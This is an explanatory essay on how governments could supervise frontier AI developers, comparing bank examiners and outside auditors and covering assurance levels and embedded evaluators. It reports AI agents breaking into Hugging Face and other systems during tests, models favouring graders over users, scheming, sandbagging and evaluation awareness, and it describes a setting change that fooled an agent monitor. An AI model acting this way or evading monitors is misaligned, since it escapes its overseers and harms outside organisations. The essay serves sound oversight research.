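# How institutions can oversee AI systems that exceed their examiners' expertise

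## What examiners do, and how an AI system can outrun them

Supervision is a kind of regulation in which officials continuously monitor particular firms, see documents the firms do not publish, and use their own judgement about when to step in. Officials have supervised American banks for more than a century, and governments also supervise aviation and nuclear power. Some researchers now want the same for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. Their proposal has to account for AI systems that may be better than the inspector at the relevant work, and at some tasks better than anyone the inspector could consult, a problem bank examiners have faced only in part.

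### What a bank examiner does

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sends examiners to inspect the banks it supervises. They first choose what to examine, mostly based on where they think the risks lie, and send the bank a list of the documents they want and the people they will interview. Then they read the documents, test procedures, question staff and managers, and judge how well the bank handles its risks and whether it has the money to withstand them. They give the bank their conclusions in writing. When they find a weakness, they issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", a confidential instruction to fix it, or a more urgent version if the problem is serious or lingering. They later test the fix. A bank that does nothing can expect a lower rating or a formal enforcement action.

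At the largest banks this work never really stops. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes it from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had about 675 people in its supervision group at the end of 2014. Each of the biggest firms had its own team of eight to twenty-one people, plus about nine specialists in areas such as credit risk and liquidity risk. Some team members dealt with the firm's chief financial officer, others with the heads of its business lines. Team heads could stay for at most five years, partly to keep staff from adopting the bank's point of view, and typically left after a little over two. The paper distinguishes supervision from regulation, which is the writing of rules. Supervisors check compliance with the rules, but they also look for unsafe practices that no rule mentions.

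There is some evidence that examiners' access to banks matters. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts examiners' ratings from public data alone, with 70 to 80% accuracy. The model's errors could reflect private information, the examiner's temperament or noise. Private information seems to explain at least some of them, because examiners who are based farther from the bank, and so presumably see less of it, give ratings closer to the model's predictions.

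*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, reduces supervision to two elements, information gathering and discretionary authority. Officials can access non-public documents, meetings and employees without first opening an investigation. If they see something worrying, they can choose whether to raise it informally, demand changes, delay a product or impose a formal penalty. A supervisor, then, is a public or publicly mandated body that holds both powers on a continuing basis, and an examiner is a member of its staff who inspects a firm and judges what they find.

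Much existing AI law requires less than this. Kodama and Chen (2026) summarise the duties that California and the European Union place on frontier developers, including incident reports, model evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A duty to file a report is not supervision unless somebody can also ask about what the report leaves out and act on the answer.

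Wills would have a legislature bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. The supervisor would start with regular reports and with spreading good safety practice among developers. If it found serious risks, it could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. It could also learn about capabilities a company has discovered but not announced, and how the company uses its own models. Kwon and Casper (2026), who studied the American and European rules of 2025, think those rules handle such internal use badly. A one-time compliance check misses later changes to a system, and a regulator may have no independent way to learn that the system exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, take the compatible view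 that statutes should cover large developers as firms rather than particular models or uses.

Wills is cautious about recommending supervision because officials with discretion may use it arbitrarily, or go easy on an industry that can pay them far more than the state does. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the essay, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim, where the aim outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually work, which is the condition in doubt for AI.

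### Three gaps

People who doubt it tend to say that AI companies are "ahead" of government. That can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Outrunning examiners can mean an expertise gap, in which the firm's staff know more than the examiner. Such gaps are old. A trader who built a pricing model understands it better than the examiner who asks about it, and in 2014 the New York Fed had the equivalent of 27 people working on model risk across all its firms. A reactor's operators know their plant better than a visiting inspector, and an aircraft maker's engineers know the airframe better too. Wills lists aviation and nuclear power among the fields where supervision is well established even though private firms have more expertise than government. Examiners can still supervise these firms because somebody knows the answer. They can make the engineer explain, hire someone who used to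 do the job, or put the same question to a rival firm and compare the answers.

An AI system can also outrun its examiners by producing more than anyone can read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in April the company's model Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A competent engineer could judge whether any one of those fixes was sound, but an examiner with a dozen other things to look at is not going to read them all. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the news site The Decoder.

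Finance has long had a milder version of this problem. Regulators use software to monitor American share trading because people could not read the record of every trade. This works well partly because trades, unlike code and research notes, are recorded in a standard form. Random sampling helps catch ordinary errors but is much less useful for finding a rare, serious one, particularly if a person or an AI system has hidden it. Periodic reports and committee meetings may also be too slow. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, expect AI trading and treasury systems to compress a financial crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours.

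The comprehension gap, where no human can judge the work, is new. Superhuman performance does not create this gap by itself. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. By April 2026, its Mythos Preview model averaged a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. An examiner can check this result without following the model's reasoning, by running the code, timing it and seeing whether it still passes the correctness tests.

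Judgement about research is harder to check. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time. The test is biased against the humans, since Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong, and the judge was another Claude. Even so, professionals working in their own field often chose the worse path, and the judge needed to know the outcome to decide which path was better. An examiner usually has to decide before the outcome is known, for example whether a plan is safe or whether a model will behave the same way when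 nobody is testing it.

Banks before 2008 also held securities that hardly anyone understood, but people had designed those securities, and other people could work out how they functioned given enough time. By contrast, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that banks generally cannot explain how their AI works or how it reaches decisions. If an examiner asks a bank's treasurer to justify such a decision, the treasurer may be unable to, and so may everyone else at the bank. Hiring better examiners narrows the expertise gap, and hiring more of them helps a little with volume, but neither helps much when nobody knows the answer.

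### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that the figure was 90% by late October, when the company published its stock-market filing. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

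OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using tools. OpenAI also said it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

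AI agents' research ability is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and did well at monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). In OpenAI's September count, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

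People still choose the problems and correct the work, and the main difficulty for an examiner today would probably be the volume of work, though some of it is already hard for examiners to understand. But the developers already rely on AI to check AI. A Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in, and a Claude judge decides which coding sessions count as successes. OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose. An examiner who asks for the review records will find that they include Claude's assessments of code Claude wrote. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and it concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

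### Judging the system and checking the process

An examiner can work in two ways. One is to test the system and reach a capability judgement, which is a finding about what the system can do or tends to do. The other is process verification, which means checking how the developer trained, tested and deployed the system.

Suppose an examiner is worried that a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. For a capability judgement, the examiner sets the model tasks of that kind and studies its answers. For process verification, the examiner checks whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, on the version it released, and whether anybody with the power to stop the release read the results. The comprehension gap affects capability judgements most, because somebody has to understand the answers and be confident that the model was not holding back. Process verification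 instead takes records, access and patience, but a developer can follow every procedure faithfully and still produce a dangerous system if the procedures were the wrong ones.

Eisenbach and colleagues describe a bank supervision strategy in which the firm is responsible for identifying and managing its risks, while the Federal Reserve makes sure that it has strong processes for doing so. The Fed also makes its own assessment of the firm's capital and liquidity.

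The right balance is disputed even there. In August 2026 two other American bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted a joint rule meant to put material financial risk ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. According to the OCC's summary, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may demand changes only over an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. The full text in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 2 November, records critics' objections that the rule would stop examiners from catching trouble early. Some critics called weak policies and procedures a leading indicator of financial risk. The agencies answered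 that these critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. Examiners may still offer "supervisory observations" about poor procedures, which the bank may ignore. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

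Bank supervisors can focus less on paperwork because they can examine capital, earnings and losses, which are all measured in dollars. AI supervisors would find this harder because there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. If they stopped examining process, they would have to rely on judgements about capability just as those become harder to make.

### Six answers

What should a supervisor do about all this? There are six main proposals, and a supervisor could adopt several at once.

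- Build expertise in-house, by hiring and keeping staff who can question a developer's researchers without depending on the developer to tell them what the answers mean.
- Borrow it from outside evaluators, some of them embedded evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.
- Examine AI with AI, including models made by the supervised firms, on the view that people cannot read the output fast enough or, eventually, well enough. Danielsson and Uthemann want something like this for banks, with the supervisor's AI querying the bank's AI directly.
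- Verify how developers build their systems, where possible with attestation, meaning evidence (usually cryptographic) that lets an outsider confirm that a stated computation or procedure took place.
- Pay insiders to report, typically with a share of the penalty, since employees may know what no inspection would turn up.
- Hold back what examiners cannot examine, so that a developer may not deploy a system, or perhaps may not train it, until somebody can give good grounds for thinking it safe.

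## The case for building expertise inside the supervisor

Officials know less than the banks, reactor operators and aircraft makers they supervise, but they learned much of what they know by supervising them. Wills thinks this makes supervision well suited to AI, because fixed rules would quickly become outdated and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Officials could build expertise, watch for early warnings, and impose strict requirements only once they found a need for them. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, since an agency with discretion can be more lenient with a firm that has been open with it.

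All of this depends on staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis to AI, and wants AI regulators to have the kind of technical capacity that central banks have. A regulator with its own machine-learning experts could check a developer's claims instead of relying on them. These experts would need to know which tests a careful team would have run and notice when one is missing, but they wouldn't need to be better than the developer's researchers.

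### Dedicated continuous supervision

Inspectors visit most regulated companies occasionally, but they watch nuclear plants and the largest banks more or less all the time. Under this arrangement, known as dedicated continuous supervision, the same officials follow the same firm and receive information about it throughout the year.

Large banks send their supervisors figures at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, and reading these reports takes up most of the supervisors' time. The supervisors also meet regularly with people at the bank, from board members to specialists in one line of business. In these meetings, New York Fed staff ask questions like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", which aren't on any reporting form. A few times a year, supervisors examine a single subject in depth. They can also make unexpected requests, so a bank can't prepare only for the scheduled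 ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants, and the OCC stations examiners at big banks. British regulators supervise banks in much the same way, but mostly without stationing examiners there. An AI supervisor could probably do most of its work remotely too. But examiners should closely study a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only at the developer's offices, because each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

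A team that follows one developer all year would learn what is normal there, including which tests the company usually runs before a training decision and who inside the company tends to object. Developers concentrate their safety testing around product releases, but Mehta points out that they often use their most capable models internally first, where few rules apply. An inspector who came only for the release could therefore arrive months after the company began using the model.

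This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest regime to eight bank holding companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy proposal of the same name, counts roughly five frontier developers. A government could afford to give each one a team of 15 to 20 people, as the eight largest bank holding companies had in 2014, which would take 75 to 100 people in total, plus specialists.

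Supervisors who follow firms one at a time can miss risks that span several firms, though. Before 2008, bank supervisors watched individual banks closely and paid too little attention to how trouble at one would spread to others. They have since added "horizontal" examinations, in which they look at the same issue at several banks at once. An AI supervisor would want these from the start, for instance to check whether a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on its rivals' models.

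### Who the examiners answer to

Part of the case for expertise inside the supervisor is democratic. Public examiners answer to ministers, legislators and courts, whereas a company's safety team answers to its chief executive and an outside evaluator answers to its clients or funders. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel worries that if only the industry understands the technology, officials will end up approving judgements that somebody else has made. Von Knebel also accepts that regulators can't learn what they need without dealing closely with the firms.

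In-house expertise matters most for measurement. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to develop one with the developers. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. Khan would still take the industry's advice, but wants the agency to publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say over the text. The agency can keep the final say only if it employs people who know enough to disagree with the industry's advice.

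The democratic argument has two problems. Supervisors get candid information partly by promising to keep it confidential, so the public usually can't see how well they use it. A government may also want that information for other purposes. Mehta worries that officials could turn a safety-reporting system into a tool for surveillance, or for punishing companies that have fallen out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include penalties for using the data outside its stated purpose, a right to challenge decisions in court, and an expiry date, after which the system would continue only if legislators renewed it.

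### What public bodies have now

The British government set up its AI Security Institute as a research body without statutory powers, so the institute relies on developers to let it test their models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and advertised research jobs paying between about £65,000 and £145,000.

The EU AI Office is in nearly the opposite position. It is part of the European Commission and had just over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. But according to Mehta, the Act mostly doesn't cover systems that a company builds purely for its own use.

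CAISI has evaluated models before release in partnership with their developers. It cannot compel developers to report incidents and has no enforcement mandate over such reports. In 2025 the government redirected it towards standards and innovation, and its evaluations concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Khan says a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks this would fall short of what CAISI needs for expert staff and classified computing facilities well before it fell short of what the tests need for computing power.

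The British have gathered expertise without much legal power, the Europeans have legal power but a smaller technical staff, and the Americans have so far given their evaluator limited amounts of both.

New York has gone further than the federal government in one respect, by placing an AI office inside its financial regulator. The state's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits within the Department of Financial Services and reports to its superintendent.

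*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sets out the duties. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Those with revenue of at least $500 million must also pay a share of the office's running costs and, every three months, send it a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can write rules that could add reporting requirements, according to another law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

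The office is the beginning of a supervisor, but probably not yet a full one. It will regularly receive non-public information and have some discretion to ask for more. Neither law firm mentions a power to inspect a developer, question its staff or delay a release. The quarterly summaries cover whatever assessments the developer has chosen to carry out, and DWT advises companies to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its registration statement. For more serious violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each one after that.

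The office is also tiny. It announced its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. Registration for large developers opened on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

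A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would let regulators scrutinise how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed outsiders and possibly limit developers' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). But even the existing law may not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a light national standard, and DWT considers New York's a prime target.

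### Pay, and where the staff go next

Governments may struggle to hire the right people. Wills concedes that states are often unwilling to match private salaries, and suggests attracting people with the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its semiconductor programme, CHIPS for America. Khan thinks these rules solve slow hiring but don't narrow the pay gap.

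However, legislatures have some control over what examiners earn. Paying 100 examiners $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly half of what the draft House bill implies for CAISI, and a government could recover the money from developers through fees. Some leading researchers would still earn much more in industry, but a supervisor does not need most of them. The harder obstacle is political, since a legislature would have to accept paying examiners several times what other officials earn.

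Those examiners would also come from the companies they examine, and many would go back. Khan thinks this is close to unavoidable because the relevant expertise barely exists outside the frontier developers. An official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it gently, though the evidence is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness is a sign of competence. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later went to industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Making officials wait before they can join a supervised firm guards against this but deters some good candidates, who would be giving up their best next job.

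Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen even when no official hopes for a job there. Officials who spend years with the same impressive people may start to think like them. A firm can also flood officials with complicated material, or show them only the favourable part of it. AI makes the flooding easier, since a developer's models can write a thousand pages of safety documentation in an afternoon. Von Knebel uses aviation as a warning, despite its long record of supervision. Boeing had won the right to certify much of its own work. Serious safety problems went undetected as a result, and this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. The brief argues that underfunded regulators are the easiest to capture because they depend most on the firm for information and staff.

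Bank supervisors have some defences against capture, such as moving examiners between firms, having other officials review their work, and assigning someone to argue the opposite case. The main protection is to break up a dedicated team every few years, but this weakens the team's main benefit, its deep knowledge of one firm. A New York Fed team head typically stayed about two years, which is not long to learn a company whose technology changes every few months. Keeping good records and staggering departures would help, but a supervisor will still have to give up some knowledge of the firm for protection against capture, or some protection for knowledge.

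### When the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal shows how much can depend on staffing. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law for any reason, including a shortage of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

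If five developers each release four models a year, CAISI has 20 to evaluate. If each evaluation takes a team six weeks, one team can finish about eight a year and two teams can finish 16. At least four models will then reach the public without a completed evaluation, even if every developer obeys the law. A third team would be enough if releases were evenly spaced, but competitors tend to release at about the same time. If AI then doubles the pace of development, the agency will need twice as many teams to evaluate the same share of models.

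The rule therefore works only as well as the agency can carry it out, and it fails when the agency is busiest. That may well be when several companies are racing and an evaluation is most useful. The rule would also give a developer that dislikes being evaluated a reason to lobby for a small CAISI budget, or to submit its model when the queue is long. Khan calls the automatic permission the crux of the proposal.

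Without a deadline, an agency could block a product indefinitely by never finishing its evaluation, whether from caution, incompetence or political pressure, and nobody would have to defend the decision. OpenAI also says that policymakers should add duties only as CAISI gets the people and money to perform them. Khan suggests keeping the deadline but either matching the funding to the number of evaluations or giving the agency a limited extension when it runs late. An extension seems better than automatic release, though a permanently understaffed agency would use it up on every model. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

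### Silicon Valley Bank

An agency can also do too little even when it understands the problem and has the staff, access and legal power to act. The standard example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 under Federal Reserve supervision. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. When customers became alarmed, they withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

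Examiners were able to understand all of this, since interest-rate risk is one of the first things they learn about. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the bank collapsed, they were planning to downgrade its rating for that risk and had not delivered an enforcement action they had started work on in the summer of 2022.

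The review blamed the examiners for failing to appreciate how serious the bank's problems were as it grew, and for not making it fix the ones they had found. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Some people conclude that examiners need to be able to act earlier, on less proof. Others conclude that examiners spread their attention over dozens of findings and did not press hard enough on the one that could cause the bank to fail, a view that suits defenders of the August 2026 rule on bank supervision.

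Either way, it is an uncomfortable precedent for AI. The bank's losses were recorded in dollars on its books, and the examiners still wanted more evidence. An examiner who suspects that a model behaves differently outside of tests will have much weaker evidence to show a superior, and the developer will have better-paid experts to dispute it. Hiring excellent staff makes it more likely that someone in the agency will see the problem, but it doesn't ensure that the agency will act.

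Mehta treats finding a risk and acting on it as separate problems, and would settle part of the response in advance. Working groups would prepare plans, such as cutting a model off from a network, for different kinds of danger. Some controls would tighten automatically as "effective compute-at-risk" rose. This measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. If a model's reach score doubled, the measure would double too, and the company might then have to arrange more independent testing or limit the model's access to tools.

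A rule like this would have made it harder for supervisors to wait at Silicon Valley Bank, but somebody still has to assign the scores. A developer would gain from a low autonomy score, much as banks have gained from favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Mehta proposes a standard scoring table that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, with outside audits and penalties for misreporting. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit, and that such numbers could give false assurance if nobody can check what went into them.

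## The case for borrowing expertise from outside evaluators

A supervisor that cannot hire enough specialists could rely on the several small organisations, including METR, that already examine frontier models. They would test the models and read the training records, while the state would decide who was qualified and check the quality of their work. The United States oversees company audits in roughly this way. Private firms audit listed companies, and a nonprofit board that answers to the securities regulator inspects the auditors and can bar the bad ones.

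In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how outside auditing could work for AI. Auditors would use non-public information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Some auditors would be companies and others nonprofits. An accreditation programme would certify them by level and speciality, and an "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of that body's standards but wouldn't have to run the tests. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that could expect to get some of the auditing work.

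The main argument for borrowing expertise is that few people have it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But catching a model that schemes, or secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes different skills, and those skills don't help a company sell anything. One organisation can build them and use them at every developer. A government agency could do this too, though it would have to hire the same few people on government pay. Apollo adds that sharing specialists works only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry, since they can't divide their work among developers if only one is willing to be assessed.

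The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more guarded. It accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised knowledge, and that they may be especially helpful in classified areas where a company lacks the data. But it sees their work as a complement to a company's internal safety processes, not a replacement.

### Four levels of assurance

A developer can truthfully say that outsiders assessed its model even if they only sent it questions for three weeks. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that a light check isn't mistaken for a thorough one. Each level combines a length of time, a depth of access and a degree of confidence in the result.

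| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they can find | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the interface that outside software uses; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; anything the company hides on purpose |
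| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | Negligence; flattering selection of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision the auditors choose | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
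| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers; the hardware; premises and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose again that an examiner is worried that a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. At AAL-1, auditors would give the model such tasks and report whether it completed them. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose, and check that customers were using the same model. AAL-3 auditors would know about the unreleased models the company's engineers use. Only at AAL-4 could anyone be confident that the company wasn't running another copy somewhere with the safeguards removed.

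The paper's main concern is that auditors may draw the wrong conclusion about a company even when their findings about what they examined are correct. The public product may be well controlled while a riskier internal model is not. A finding may also become outdated when engineers loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, which can happen within days. A company may also defend its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so a thief can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors approved.

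At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they investigate that possibility, but according to the paper, someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even that person. The paper says it may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, for example.

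They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. If AAL-3 cost $5 million a year for each of five frontier developers, the total would be $25 million, a quarter of the annual funding that the draft House bill implies for CAISI, so money is probably not the main obstacle. In January 2026, they thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones, so for now even the audits they recommend would depend on the company's good faith.

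### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release and tested it over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, for instance if the model starts running copies of itself without permission or sabotages the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Third, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may lead it to behave better than usual.

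The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem of timing. OpenAI's agents broke in during internal testing, so even a perfect test of the final version would have come too late. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents during cybersecurity tests, in which its models got onto the internet through badly configured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

Training can also change a model's goals. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour the grader's criteria over the user's request during this training. An evaluator with copies of the model from different stages can see when the change began and look for its cause. An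 evaluator with only the final copy may be testing a model that has already learned to do what scores well with graders, and that may treat the evaluator as another grader.

Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to carry on safely. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) states them roughly as follows:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
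- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would notice.

Someone who has only the finished model can test the claim about provoking it, and perhaps part of the claim about its reasoning. Testing the other two claims requires the developer's records.

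An evaluator can get some of these records without working inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and the raw "chains of thought" that models write while working through a problem, and told METR how they were using and monitoring AI internally. METR judged each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for releases. But METR had to work largely from what the companies told it, and it needed their approval to publish non-public facts.

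### Working inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes the fullest case for embedding evaluators. The paper proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, including access to computer systems, documents and staff. If an evaluator asked for something else, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

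METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting caused the company's systems to mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to look at it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Since one visitor found this in three weeks while looking at only part of the monitoring, there were probably more flaws.

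Embedding evaluators at the developer may also be safer than remote testing. To let outsiders study a model closely from their own offices, a developer has to send credentials or other sensitive material over the internet, and thieves could steal this material from an evaluator with weak security. On site, the developer can provide the laptops, log what evaluators do and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect and have read-only access to the relevant systems.

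Charnock and colleagues would have outside evaluators begin by examining how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what stops those agents from doing harm, and whether its models are aligned with what it intends. The evaluators would work continuously, because the systems change too quickly for an annual visit, and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would say whether the removed information mattered to their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious problems would go to the board.

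Developers have reasons to be wary of letting outside evaluators in. An evaluator who walks around the office may overhear trade secrets and later take a job with a competitor. A waiting period before such moves would help, and some American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court made the bank hand over a security consultant's report on what went wrong. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence against itself, a risk its rivals can avoid by keeping evaluators out.

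Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of the exercise is to find problems. That seems right, but it is also a good argument for making embedded assessment compulsory, so that the more open companies aren't the only ones taking the risk. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company cancel the reports that the public most needed to see.

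### The pledges of September and the agreements of November

The idea moved quickly from research papers to public promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was committing to embedded evaluators whether or not others did. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

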